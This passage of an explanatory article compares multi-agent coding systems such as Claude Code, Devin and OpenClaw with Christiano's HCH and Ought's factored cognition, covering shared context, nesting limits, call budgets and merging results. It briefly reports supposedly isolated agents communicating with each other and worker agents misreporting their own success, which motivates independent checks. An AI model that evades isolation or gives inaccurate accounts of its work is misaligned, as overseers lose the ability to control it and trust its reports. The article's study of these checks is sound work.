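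A fork mostly satisfies the first principle. But Yan didn't think that full traces solve the problem when subagents work in parallel. In a session recorded in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), he pointed out that they still can't see the decisions the others are making. Suppose the lead agent in the refund example starts two forks, one to write the customer's email and one to write a monthly export for the accounts department. Both know about the half cents, but nobody has discussed how to show a negative amount. One fork writes −$5.01 and the other writes ($5.01), so the two documents don't match, even though either format would be fine alone.

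In 2025, Yan preferred a single agent, or several working in sequence, each with the full history of the ones before. In Ought's terms, he recommended the chain of workers over the tree. The history in a chain eventually outgrows the context window, so Cognition trained a separate model to compress it and keep the important details. Yan admitted that this takes a lot of work.

Yan made an exception for subagents that only read. In June 2025, according to *Cognition / Devin*, Claude Code's subagents answered questions but wrote no code, and they never ran in parallel with the lead agent. Yan approved of the restriction but noted that even read-only subagents can return contradictory findings, which the lead agent has to resolve without having read what they read. Anthropic has since dropped both limits. Subagents now start in the background by default, and the general-purpose subagent can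 edit files.

LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* builds on the same distinction. Two agents can read the same file without interfering with each other, but if both write to it, they may leave versions that are hard to reconcile. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, sees Anthropic's Research feature as an example of handling this well, because many agents read and one writes the answer. On this account, Yan and Anthropic hardly disagree, because they were describing different kinds of work.

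Cosine, a rival maker of coding agents, rejected Yan's argument outright. Its *You Should Build Multi-Agents* compares the argument to dismissing multi-core processors in 2005. The comparison supports Yan about as much as it supports Cosine. Multi-core processors became standard, but programs that run on them need strict rules about which core may write to shared memory and when.

Ought worked out a rule of this kind for its trees of human workers. It first assumed that the workers only think and answer. If they also act on something that changes, such as a conversation with a user or a computer that keeps its state, their actions will interfere with each other. So Ought suggested a pointer that nobody can copy. A worker who passes it on loses her own access, and each use of the pointer consumes it and returns a new one. Any number of workers can think about the computer at once, but only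 the one who holds the pointer can act on it.

### What Cognition changed its mind about

Cognition ended up close to that rule. On 22 April 2026 the company announced Yan's follow-up, "Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working", and said the landscape was different from ten months before (Cognition, 2026). Yan was more cautious in a summary on the company's blog, writing that Cognition had found "a narrower class" of multi-agent systems that works. In these systems, extra agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded.

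ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), which summarises the follow-up, describes Cognition as keeping its principles from 2025. Cognition still tries to share as much context as possible and is still wary of agents that write in parallel. In one of its new designs, a small, fast model does the work and can consult a larger model when it gets stuck. If the small model chooses which facts to pass on, it may leave out one that the larger model needs. Cognition found that it worked better to give the larger model a fork of the whole conversation and to encourage the small model to ask broad questions, such as what it should do next.

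Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), posted on 19 March, describes a coordinating Devin that splits a large task among other Devins. Each starts with a clean slate in its own virtual machine. These Devins write code in parallel, so the rule about writing holds only if "single-threaded" means one writer for each piece of the code rather than one for the whole job. Cognition's suggested tasks support that reading. They include replacing an icon library in independent pieces and testing each page of a website separately. The coordinator has to resolve any remaining conflicts.

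So Cognition now accepts subagents that know little, as long as their work needs little shared knowledge. It hasn't solved the problem in the Flappy Bird example. ZenML's list of open problems includes how a child agent should report a discovery that should change its siblings' work, and how to pass context between agents without overwhelming the recipient.

Better models have probably helped too. In the Latent Space podcast episode *The Age of Async Agents*, Cole Murray, who built an open-source system for running coding agents in the background, said that from about December 2025 models could go from a specification to a finished set of changes with very little friction, provided the specification was good enough. A brief is a specification of this kind, so better models help more when the brief is good than when it is bad. Yan told jxnl.co that a good engineer keeps track of what a colleague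 knows and doesn't know, and he thought that models in 2025 were not yet good at this.

### Why a subagent may do better knowing less

A fork carries an entire long conversation, and models tend to make worse decisions as their context grows, an effect engineers call context rot. In the refund example, the fork has to find the rounding rule among an hour of searches and failed attempts, while the fresh subagent finds it in the second paragraph of its brief. If the brief is complete, the fresh subagent may well do the job better.

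Isolation helps more in code review. Cognition has a separate agent, Devin Review, check the code that Devin writes, and the two don't share context beforehand. ZenML reports that Devin Review finds an average of two bugs per pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and that about 58% of those bugs are severe, such as logic errors and security holes.

Cognition offers two explanations for the benefit of a clean start. The reviewer has a shorter context, so it can pay closer attention to the code. It also has to work out the code's purpose from the code alone, which makes it question things that the first agent accepted. For example, if the user asked for something insecure, the first agent may have built it, while a reviewer that never saw the request will object. ZenML gives no figure for a reviewer that had read the coder's conversation, so it isn't clear how many of those bugs a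 fork would have missed.

A fresh reviewer would also raise false alarms. In the refund example, it might report the rounding of half cents as a bug. Cognition sends the findings back to the Devin that wrote the code, which knows what the user wanted and can discard any that don't apply. Without this step, the two agents could get stuck in a loop or start undoing the user's decisions. But if the lead agent had misread the accounts department's rule, the same report would be the best chance of catching the mistake.

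In slides for a 2026 talk, which AI Engineer (2026) hosts, Anthropic recommends giving the evaluator its own context but warns that this doesn't by itself stop the evaluator from being lenient. A fresh context removes the influence of the earlier conversation but not of training, so two instances of the same model may overlook the same bug. HCH has the same weakness, since a copy of Hugh who checks another copy's work has all of Hugh's blind spots.

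### Subagents that continue an earlier conversation

In Claude Code, the lead agent can give most subagents more work after they finish. It receives an ID for the finished subagent and can send it a new task with a tool named `SendMessage`. The subagent resumes with its full history, including its earlier tool calls, results and reasoning. For instance, after a subagent finishes the refund tests, the lead agent could ask it to test the export as well, without explaining the rounding rule again. The exceptions are Explore and Plan, which Anthropic made one-shot and which return no ID.

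Ought's version of this is called internal dialog. A worker first creates an agent that hasn't read anything and gets a pointer to it, @1. When she sends @1 a message, she gets back a reply and a second pointer, @2, to the agent as it is after the exchange. The old pointer still works. She can go back to any earlier state and send it something else, as often as she likes:

```
@1  has read nothing
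└── @2  has written the refund tests
    ├── @3  was then asked to test the export
    └── @4  was then asked to look for gaps in the tests
```

Here the agent at @4 has received no information about the export. If the work at @3 goes badly, the worker can start again from @2.

A resumed subagent in Claude Code has only one history, which keeps growing. After the lead agent asks it for the export tests, any later message goes to an agent that has worked on them. If the subagent's context window fills up, the harness compacts its history, so some of what it knew earlier survives only in summary. Forks partly get around the limitation of a single history, since several can branch off from the same point. But a fork copies its parent's conversation as it stands, so the lead agent can't use one to go back to what a subagent knew an hour ago.

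This limit comes more from the product than from the technology. Claude Code already stores each subagent's conversation in its own file, for 30 days by default. A harness could load an old part of that file and continue from there.

Restoring a subagent's memory is easier than restoring the environment it worked in. Ought treated its agents as pure data, which no later event can alter. A subagent that resumes in the afternoon still has the morning's version of `refunds.py` in its context, but someone may have rewritten the file since.

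### Messages between agents, and teams

In a pure question-and-answer tree, two subagents with the same parent can affect each other only through that parent. Engineers have reasons to want more interaction than that. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, Epoch AI expects more instances of a model to work in parallel as tasks get longer, and points out that they often won't work independently.

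Claude Code lets subagents use `SendMessage` too. If other agents in the session have names when a subagent starts, the harness gives it a list of recipients that includes those agents and the main conversation. The list doesn't update, so it omits agents named later. In an interactive session, a subagent can also wake an agent that has finished, and that agent then reports to the subagent instead of the main conversation. This is close to what Ought intended when it let one worker pass another a pointer to an agent.

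Messages between subagents could deal with some of the conflicts that worried Yan. The subagent writing the refund email could tell the one writing the export that the email puts a minus sign in front of negative amounts. But it would first have to recognise that it had made a decision that affected the other subagent's work, and having a message channel doesn't ensure that it will.

Names are available only when the user has switched on agent teams. A team is a group of separate Claude sessions that the first session starts and supervises. Its members can message each other. They can also create, list and update tasks, using tools that Anthropic withholds from ordinary background subagents. Another feature, cross-session messaging, lets Claude message the user's other sessions, including some on other machines.

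A subagent treats a message from the agent that started it as a normal instruction. But no agent's message counts as the user's approval for an action that needs permission, and none can change a subagent's permission settings. The user can also open a running subagent's transcript and write to it directly, so a subagent may know something its parent doesn't.

Files are an older and less visible channel. Subagents start in the same folder as the main conversation unless they have a worktree, so the others can read any file that one of them writes. The folder is in effect shared memory, even if nobody planned to use it that way.

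Claude Code also has a deliberate form of memory. A user can give a type of subagent its own notes folder, which lasts from one conversation to the next. Each time such a subagent starts, the harness puts up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main notes file into its system prompt. A code reviewer that worked out the shop's rounding rule on Monday could write it down and have it on Thursday, even if Thursday's brief doesn't mention it. If the notes are part of the project, colleagues' reviewers can use them too. Weak HCH lacks this accumulated learning in Zhu's example of the tree that has to build a rocket. With such notes, the same brief can get different answers on different days, depending on what earlier subagents wrote down.

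A managed Devin has its own virtual machine, so it doesn't share a working folder with its siblings by default, and Cognition describes no way for siblings to write to each other. But the coordinator can send a managed Devin instructions or corrections during a task, and it can read the full record of what that Devin did, including where it got stuck. Cognition wants the coordinator to use these records to split up the next task better. This resembles Ought's reflection, in which a parent inspects the work below it. In Claude Code, by contrast, a subagent's tool calls and intermediate results stay out of the parent's conversation.

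Agents may not behave as designed. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with each other, which is a reason to check isolation rather than assume it.

### Which of these features weak HCH rules out

Most of the routes that break weak HCH are allowed in strong HCH, where copies can message each other and use shared memory.

| How information reaches a subagent | Weak HCH | Strong HCH |
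|---|---|---|
| A brief | Fits | Fits |
| Instruction files | Fit, as things Hugh already knows | Fit |
| Files that no agent changes during the task | Fit, as reference material | Fit |
| A fork's copy of the conversation | Fits, as a very long question | Fits |
| A follow-up from the parent to a resumed subagent | Ruled out, though the parent can come close | Fits |
| Messages between subagents, or within a team | Ruled out | Fit |
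| Files that several agents read and change | Ruled out | Fit, as shared memory |
| Notes from earlier conversations | Ruled out | Fit only if the memory can outlast one question |
| A message from the user to a running subagent | Ruled out | Ruled out, because it comes from outside the tree |

A follow-up question from the parent is the smallest of the departures. In weak HCH, a parent could send the second question to a new copy, along with the first question and its answer. The new copy would lack only what the first copy had read but left out of its answer. That can be a lot when a subagent has read 40 files and returned one paragraph, but the information still passes only between parent and child.

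When subagents can message their siblings and edit shared files, Ought's rule that a node should help whoever created it is no longer enough. A subagent that edits a shared file may help its parent but harm a sibling that neither of them was thinking about.

Whether a session stayed within weak HCH depends on which of these features the agents used. A lead agent that sends out five Explore subagents and reads their reports has built a small weak-HCH tree, as far as communication goes, even though the software would have let it run a team. Claude Code keeps a separate transcript for each subagent, so anyone with access to the transcripts can look for messages between agents and for files that one agent wrote and another read.

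## How many levels of delegation are allowed

A lead agent that sends out five Explore subagents has a tree with one layer below the top. Hugh's tree has no fixed number of layers, because every copy of him can consult another. Until June 2026, Claude Code allowed only one layer. It now allows three unless the user changes the setting, and other systems have their own limits.

### How Claude Code's limit has changed

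In 2025 only the main conversation in Claude Code could start subagents. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, a June 2026 guide by a company that makes Claude Code add-ons, quotes Anthropic's rule from that period: "Subagents cannot spawn other subagents." Anthropic advised users who needed more layers to run subagents one after another from the main conversation. The lead agent in Research also runs subagents one after another to make up for its missing layers.

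Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, announced nesting on 9 June 2026, with version 2.1.172. He set the limit at five levels "to start" and described nesting as a way to manage context better. In one of Claude Fast's examples, a user wants to know why an online checkout has become slow, and the lead agent starts one subagent for each possible cause. The subagent investigating the database has to compare the server logs with the code. Before nesting, it had to read the logs itself, which filled its context window. Now it can start another subagent to read the logs and report only the relevant line.

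Anthropic changed the limits several times over the next two months:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Up to five levels of subagents |
| 17 July | At most 200 subagents per session |
| 21 July | No nesting by default, and at most 20 subagents running at once |
| 24 July | Up to three layers by default |
| 3–7 August | No more limit of 200 per session |

For part of this time, the limit of five applied only to background subagents. Foreground subagents could start chains of any length until Anthropic fixed the bug, so some trees in Claude Code briefly had no depth limit, as in HCH.

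Anthropic wrote in its changelog that the cap of 200 was meant to stop "runaway delegation loops", and the cap of 20 to stop one message from starting an unlimited number of agents. It gave no reason for turning nesting off by default on 21 July. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates*, listed the nesting change as a breaking change and advised people who relied on several layers to set the limit themselves. Nesting came back three days later with version 2.1.219, which also introduced Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Week 30 · July 20–24, 2026* (2026). Perhaps Anthropic trusted the new model to delegate more sensibly, but that is a guess. Anthropic then announced in *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) that it was removing the cap of 200 so that long sessions would no longer refuse new subagents.

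According to Anthropic, the default in November 2026 was still three layers, with up to 20 subagents running at once and no limit on the total. Users can change the depth with `CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_SUBAGENT_SPAWN_DEPTH`, and a value of 1 turns nesting off. Claude Fast's guide describes the limit of five as fixed, which was true in June but is now out of date. The guide also leaves open whether the five levels included the main conversation. Anthropic now counts only the layers below it.

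### What a subagent does at the limit

At the depth limit, Claude Code withholds the Agent tool. The subagent does the work itself and returns a single summary. (A fork at the limit still has the tool in its list but gets an error if it uses it.) In the checkout example, the branch about the database might go like this:

```
Main conversation: why has the checkout become slow?
└── Layer 1: is the database the cause?
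    └── Layer 2: do the server logs show slow queries?
        └── Layer 3: what do the 40 log files from Tuesday show?
                     (cannot delegate)
```

A copy of Hugh who got the question at layer 3 could ask about each of the 40 files separately, but the subagent has to get through all of them in its own context window. Either one is a base case if it answers without delegating. Hugh's copy would do that only if she could answer without help, whereas the subagent does it because its position in the tree doesn't allow it to delegate.

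The difference disappears when the question at layer 3 is easy. Even when the question is hard, the subagent can do far more than Ought's worker could in 15 minutes. It can keep making tool calls for a long time, and it could write a short program to search all 40 files for slow queries. If its report is incomplete, its parent can start new subagents for the remaining files. So the missing tool matters most when each piece must be read closely and the pieces don't all fit in one context window.

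The parent may not notice that this has happened. Vaniver, in a comment on Christiano's post, suggested that Hugh could pass down a count of how often the question had already been divided, and pass up an admission that he couldn't make progress. When a Claude Code subagent reaches the maximum number of turns set in its definition, the harness similarly marks its output as partial. Anthropic describes no such mark for a subagent that needed to delegate and couldn't. A report from layer 3 therefore looks the same to the parent whether the question was simple or the subagent struggled with it.

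A subagent's definition can list the tools it may use. If the list leaves out the Agent tool, the subagent can't delegate, so it is a base case at every layer, even layer 1. Anthropic's sample code reviewer, for example, can only read and search files.

The cap on how many subagents run at once can also limit the number of levels. When 20 are running, an attempt to start another fails, and Claude gets an error message with an instruction not to retry. Suppose the lead agent starts five subagents and each tries to start five more. A subagent waiting for its children's reports probably still counts as running, so the first layer takes five slots and only 15 of the 25 subagents in the second layer can start. Those 15 can't start a third layer until a running subagent finishes. They have the tool and permission to delegate further, but they will probably do the work themselves.

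The same tree would fit under the cap if its branches ran one at a time, because one subagent at layer 1, one at layer 2 and five at layer 3 use only seven slots. The user can also raise the cap, and sessions with a setting called ultracode are exempt from it.

### Giving each question a share of a budget

Ought's limit, the n in f(x, n), applies to the whole tree, not to its depth. Ought proposed to enforce it by giving every worker a budget of calls. When a worker asks a sub-question, she sets the maximum share of her budget it may use. The answer comes back with a record of how much was used, and only that amount is deducted from her budget. Christiano had used the same strategy in ALBA, an earlier implementation of his scheme.

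With a budget of 155 calls, the checkout investigation might look like this:

```
Why has the checkout become slow?            155 calls
├── Is it the cache?            up to 20, uses 3    (152 left)
├── Is it the payment service?  up to 20, uses 12   (140 left)
└── Is it the database?         up to 140
```

The worker on the database can use her 140 calls on one long chain of questions or on many short ones. A worker with no budget left has to answer by herself, so a budget imposes base cases, just as a depth limit does. A depth limit puts them at the same layer on every branch, however hard the branch is, while a budget puts them where somebody judged that a question deserved few calls.

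The weakness is that the parent has to make this judgement before anyone has looked into the question. Anthropic's early Research agents were bad at it, and Anthropic had to give them rules. For workspaces that stay open after a first answer, Ought suggested, as its best guess, starting each sub-question with a small share and increasing it if the question turned out to need more.

The closest thing in Claude Code to Ought's n was a cap of 200 subagents per session, which no longer exists. Users can also limit a session's spending in dollars. Once a session reaches that limit, Claude can't start more subagents, and those running in the background stop. The cap covered the whole session, as the spending limit does, and Anthropic describes no way for a subagent to reserve part of the allowance for one of its children. One branch could therefore use it all and leave nothing for the others. Unlike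 a stopped subagent, Ought's worker with an empty budget can still answer with what she knows.

### How large the trees are

If every node starts b subagents and there are d layers, the number of subagents is

b + b² + … + bᵈ

Three layers with five subagents per node contain 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 subagents. Christiano guessed that a tree with ten levels, where each person gets ten questions and a day, might get from no calculus to general relativity. If the person at the top counts as a level, there are nine layers below her.

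| Tree | Children per node | Layers below the top | Nodes below the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's default depth | 5 | 3 | 155 |
| Claude Code's limit in June 2026 | 5 | 5 | 3,905 |
| Christiano's guess | 10 | 9 | 1,111,111,110 |

The first two rows assume five children per node. A subagent in Claude Code can start five more after reading the first five reports, so 155 isn't a maximum. But Christiano's tree is about seven million times as large.

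A shallow tree could in principle match a deeper one by being very wide. With three layers, each node would need about 1,035 subagents. If each subagent returned a 1,000-token report, the reports alone would fill a million-token context window. The deeper tree avoids this because each parent reads only ten answers.

Depth also affects how long the work takes. If each person in Christiano's tree asks all ten questions at the same time, each level adds a day and the tree finishes in ten days. If each person must wait for one answer before asking the next question, the tree takes 1.1 billion days. HCH avoids these delays by having the machine reply instantly. Claude Code's subagents take time to reply, and with 20 running at a time, even the tree of 155 needs at least eight batches.

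Commenters on Christiano's post also doubted how much could be achieved through so many short days of work. Kennaway accepted that the recursion ends if Hugh asks only smaller questions, but he couldn't see what Hugh gained beyond getting the answer he would have reached alone faster. That speed is a large gain when the work would take three million years, because no Hugh lives that long. The more serious worry, from cousin_it, was how little anyone can learn in a day. He asked Christiano to describe a typical day at different levels of the tree, and the thread has no reply. Rafael Harth pointed out that HCH is a family of trees, one for each choice of person and thinking time. He thought it was unclear whether any person with an hour per question would make the tree superintelligent.

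The number of nodes also overstates how much different work the tree does. Vaniver imagined Hugh trying to prove a mathematical conjecture by asking his copies for three lemmas, which they would split into smaller ones. Copies on distant branches might prove the same useful lemma thousands of times without knowing it. Ought mentions caching as a remedy. The system would save each answer and reuse it when another copy asked the same question, but both copies would have to phrase the question the same way.

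Christiano's guess would be hard to test on current models. They learned calculus and general relativity in training, so a tree of them wouldn't have to discover either one. They also work much faster than people, so a day of a person's thinking is a poor unit for comparing a tree of models with a tree of people.

### Limits in other systems

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, allows more depth than Claude Code. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives a default of five layers, which is also the maximum. Each agent can have up to five active children at a time, and the default limit across the whole system is eight running subagents. Agents in layers 1 to 4, called "orchestrators", have tools for starting children and checking on them, which the "leaves" in layer 5 lack. Each parent combines its children's results before reporting to its own parent, as in weak HCH, but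 only down to a fixed layer.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, allowed one layer of subagents and six agents at once by default in June 2026, and users could raise both limits, according to Claude Fast. Claude Code allowed five layers at that time, and users couldn't change that limit. OpenAI therefore let users decide whether extra depth was worth the cost, while Anthropic decided for everyone. Anthropic has since added a depth setting to Claude Code.

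In early 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reportedly ran a system of coding agents in which planners could start other planners. If so, the system is closer to HCH in one respect than a lead agent with ordinary subagents is, because an agent given part of the plan can divide it again.

### Recursive Language Models, with one level of recursion

Some research systems make many calls at one level instead of adding more levels. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2026) describes a system for answering questions about texts far longer than a model's context window. The system loads the text into an interactive Python session as a variable and gives the root model only a few facts about it, such as its length and how it begins. The root model then writes code that can look at parts of the text and call a language model on any of them. The code can make these calls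 in a loop, so a few lines can start thousands of separate calls, each on a different passage. The process stops when the root model puts its answer in a variable named `Final`.

The root can cut up the text and hand out the pieces without reading them, which is close to how Ought's worker uses a pointer to handle her list of a million items. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the model Qwen3-Coder made a separate call for each line of a text of more than 1,000 lines, producing a one-layer tree with several times as many nodes as the 155-node tree. A lead agent in Claude Code normally has to write out each brief, which limits it to a modest number of subagents. Zhang and colleagues see this as the main weakness of ordinary subagents.

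The experiments in "Recursive Language Models" used a maximum recursion depth of one, despite the paper's title. The algorithm allows a call to start another recursive model with its own Python session, but in the experiments each call went to an ordinary language model that could only answer, so the setup made every node below the root a base case. When GPT-5 was the root, the calls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini.

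The scores with GPT-5, out of 100, were:

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Agent that summarises as it reads | Recursive model without calls | Recursive model with calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA: questions about a codebase | 24.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus: facts spread over 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 70.5 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| OOLONG: questions that depend on nearly every line | 44.0 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 56.5 |
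| OOLONG-Pairs: questions that depend on nearly every pair of lines | 0.1 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because 1,000 documents come to at least six million tokens, far more than it can read at once. The Python session alone solved most of that problem, and the calls to GPT-5-mini added only about three points. The calls added about 20 points on OOLONG, where the model has to read and classify each line and keyword search isn't enough. With Qwen3-Coder at the root, the version without calls did better on CodeQA, by 66 to 56, and slightly better on BrowseComp-Plus.

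A tree with a single layer can handle a text of ten million tokens if the text divides into pieces that make sense alone. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues saw the models divide the text only in simple ways, by cutting it into equal chunks or searching it for keywords. The researchers left deeper recursion for future work.

### What depth adds in theory

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) makes a theoretical case for deep recursion. Its "recursive model" can call itself on a subproblem, in a fresh context, and gets back only the answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes this as a stack of frames. Each call adds a frame to the top, and the running model sees only that frame, which is its active context. When the call finishes, the model returns to the frame below with the answer. As in HCH, the called model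 may solve its subproblem directly or make further calls.

Yang and colleagues prove that any problem a computer can solve has a recursive decomposition that needs exponentially less active context than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. For example, suppose a model has to find out whether any combination of settings for 20 switches obeys a set of rules. There are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations. A model that reasons in one continuous text might have to write out a million failed attempts, all of which stay in its context. A recursive model sets the first switch to "on" and passes the other 19 to a copy of itself, which does the same with the second switch, and so on. If a copy finds no combination that works, the model that called it tries "off". The stack never holds more than about 20 frames, and each is short.

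With a limit of three layers, the tree can fix only the first three switches. Each of the eight copies at the bottom must then try all 131,072 combinations of the other 17 switches in its own context window. That is an eighth of the roughly one million combinations, whereas each copy at the bottom would have only one to try if there were no limit.

A model can also save space without recursion. If it worked on the switches in a single window, it could erase each failed attempt and keep a short note of its progress. Agents that summarise their own history do something like this. Yang and colleagues prove that unlimited recursion is strictly more powerful than any method that manages a single sequence of text in this way. But a tree with a small, fixed depth seems to lose this advantage, because three layers and the main conversation make at most four frames, and one window four times as large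 could hold them all. The stack can hold more than any such window only if its depth can grow with the problem.

The theorem therefore doesn't specifically support using three layers, or even five, but it doesn't show that shallow delegation is useless either. A factor of four is tiny compared with an exponential saving, but it may still be useful to an engineer whose model has a fixed context window. The theorem also doesn't account for context rot or the time saved by working in parallel, which are two of the main reasons people use subagents.

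The theorem also doesn't show that factored cognition works, because a decomposition can exist without anyone in the tree being able to find it. Ought noted that workers with recursion and pointers can imitate any computer if each of them carries out one step of a simple machine. That makes the tree extremely powerful in theory, but somebody has to write the program first. Christiano hoped that people could find useful ways to divide a question as they went along.

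Yang and colleagues avoided this difficulty because both of their tasks had a known recursive method. They trained one model to solve logic puzzles much like the switches, and trained a second, small model from scratch on records of a program searching through Go positions. Both became more accurate on long problems while using small active contexts. This is good evidence that a model can learn a recursive procedure, though neither model had to work out for itself how to divide the problem.

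### Whether agents nest, and whether a second layer helps

The evidence on how often deployed agents use their extra layers is indirect. When nesting was new, Claude Fast found that models didn't reliably do it on their own and that users often had to ask for it by name. On 7 July Anthropic made subagents less likely to hand their entire task to another subagent, so some seem to have been delegating too much. If every subagent passed on its whole task, the result would resemble Kennaway's endless chain of Hughs. A limit of five would end the chain at the fifth subagent, which would have to do the work the first could have done.

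Later in July, Anthropic also told Claude to delegate less. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026) reports a new instruction not to start agents unless the user asks for them, even for a task with several parts. If that instruction still applies, many sessions probably have no subagents, and a third layer must be rare. Better figures should be possible because requests from subagents have included the parent agent's ID since May 2026.

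There is a small direct test of whether a second layer helps. *Think, But Don't Overthink* repeated part of the work on Recursive Language Models with two other models, and allowed a depth of two as well as one. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) gives these scores:

| Task and model | Model alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one phrase in a long text, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
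| Finding one phrase in a long text, Kimi K2 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG, Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

The second layer never improved the score and lowered it in three cases out of four. But a second layer has little use in either task. Finding a phrase needs no delegation, as the perfect scores in the first column show. OOLONG divides into lines that a model can classify one at a time, so there is no use in splitting it a second time. In HCH, a sensible Hugh would have answered these questions at layer 1, and the extra depth only gave the models more chances to make mistakes.

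Each extra layer also needs another brief, written by an agent that has seen only a brief. If each agent has a 90% chance of passing on a detail, such as the rounding rule in the refund example, the detail reaches layer 3 about 73% of the time. Claude Fast makes a similar point about vague instructions, which multiply as each subagent writes several more.

A fairer test would use tasks whose parts are themselves too large for one context window, such as the database branch of the checkout investigation. Claude Code's setting makes it easy to run the same task once with a limit of one layer and once with three. Both runs would also need the same number of tokens, or the deeper tree might do better only because it used more.

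## What comes back, and how the lead agent merges it

Extra layers can lose details on the way up as well as on the way down. In the checkout investigation, the subagent at layer 3 reads 40 log files and writes a report. Its parent adds its own findings from the code and writes a shorter report for the next agent up. The lead agent then answers the user without having read any of the log files.

In Claude Code, a subagent sends its parent only a report, not its tool calls or reasoning. Most subagents run in the background, so the report usually arrives in a later turn. In HCH, the parent likewise gets only a copy's answer, and the copy's scratch work disappears.

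One exception occurs in some applications built on Claude Code, where a subagent can finish while its own background subagent is still working. According to Anthropic, the late report then goes to the main conversation, although the lead agent never asked that question. In HCH, an answer always goes to the copy who asked.

The lead agent may summarise the reports again in its reply to the user, which can lose more details. A programmer who wants users to see a subagent's exact words has to tell the lead agent to keep them.

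### The lead agent writes a synthesis

Most often, the lead agent reads all the reports and writes something new from them. Anthropic's Research feature works this way, and so does Claude Code when several Explore subagents look at different parts of a program.

This is the closest match to an HCH parent. In Vaniver's lemma example, from the comments on Christiano's post, Hugh gets back proofs, disproofs and admissions of failure. He then either writes his conclusion or asks about new parts of the problem. He has to know which kind each answer is, because a false lemma means he needs another approach, while an unsettled one may only need more work.

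Some research systems build this distinction into their results. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), each merged result has a summary, references to the evidence and a mark showing whether the question is resolved. If time runs out, the orchestrator returns the findings it can support and lists the gaps. An ordinary report in Claude Code is free text, so it may omit any of these.

A synthesis can also be worse than the reports behind it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a lead agent's inaccurate summary can erase subagents' correct findings. *OrchestraBench* (2026) cites a study that used GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. At least one agent had the right answer in 95.5% of cases, but the combined answer was right in only 87.4%. Better merging could not close all of that gap, because agents sometimes guess correctly on multiple-choice questions and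 a lead agent can't easily tell a lucky guess from knowledge.

### A program combines the results

Claude Code can also use a script to merge results. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes how Claude writes the script, which starts subagents, keeps their results in variables and combines them. Only the final result enters the lead agent's context window, so one run can use hundreds of subagents.

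Anthropic's sample script looks for missing login checks in a web application. One subagent lists the relevant files, and then a separate subagent audits each file. The script ends with this line:

```
return audits.filter(Boolean)
```

The filter drops empty results. A subagent leaves an empty result if the user stops it, if it keeps stalling or if it hits an API error it can't recover from. Suppose there are 40 files and three audits fail. The script returns 37 results and no list of files, so the lead agent has no sign that three files went unchecked. One of them could contain the security hole. The script could easily also return the names of the failed files, but someone has to think to include that step.

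`/deep-research`, the workflow that Balić examined, now handles a similar problem better. If agents can't check a claim, perhaps because of a rate limit, the final report lists it as unverified rather than refuted.

A script can also require each subagent to answer in a fixed format. Claude Code checks the format and gives the subagent five attempts by default. The fixed format makes the results easy to sort and count, but a false answer in the right format still passes the check.

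Hugh could merge answers this way too, by writing a program on his computer that puts 40 questions to the machine and tallies the replies. But the program can only combine them in ways he thought of beforehand. If he read the 40 answers himself, he might notice that five of them name the same faulty function as the cause. A workflow can recover some of this ability to spot patterns by giving all the findings to one more subagent, and one of Anthropic's sample prompts does that to rank them and remove duplicates. When Claude writes the script for the current question, the merging still follows the parent's judgment, though the parent makes it before any answers come back. A saved workflow applies a judgment that someone made about an earlier question.

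### Merging separate copies of the code

Subagents that edit files can return changes as well as reports. If they all work in one folder, they can damage each other's work. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a Claude Code session in which one of four subagents ran `git stash` while others were writing. Nothing broke that time, but the command sets aside uncommitted changes across the whole repository, including other agents' unfinished edits.

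Worktrees prevent this. In one of Anthropic's examples, a workflow converts a website's components from JavaScript to TypeScript, and each subagent works on one file in an isolated copy. Someone then has to merge the changes, normally with Git. If two subagents changed different lines, Git keeps both changes. If they changed the same lines, Git reports a conflict for an agent or a person to resolve.

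Git compares text, so it doesn't detect conflicts in what the code is meant to do. In the refund example, the two forks that formatted negative amounts differently were editing different files, so Git would merge their work without reporting a conflict. It would also merge a change that renames a function with a change elsewhere that still uses the old name. Tests would probably catch the old name because the program would crash, but they would catch the inconsistent formatting only if somebody had written one that checked the format.

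Merging edits with Git is the poorest match to HCH. A copy in HCH could return edits as its answer, since edits are text, but the parent would have to read them to compose its own answer. With Git, the finished program can include code that the lead agent has never read.

### Subagents that check other subagents

Workers don't always report their own success accurately. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a system in which a worker agent ends each attempt with a status such as done, blocked or infeasible. Whatever the status, a separate mechanism tests whether the work meets its objective. Another mechanism looks for loops in the worker's past reports and suggests what to try next. The system needs this second mechanism because a test alone doesn't help the worker improve, but it still needs the test because past reports can't show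 whether the code is correct.

In Claude Code, the check is usually another subagent. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* recommends several patterns for this:

- A second subagent tries to find fault with each subagent's output, using a list of criteria.
- Subagents produce many ideas, and the workflow removes duplicates and keeps only those that pass a test.
- Several subagents attempt the same task in different ways, and a judge compares the attempts in pairs until one is left.

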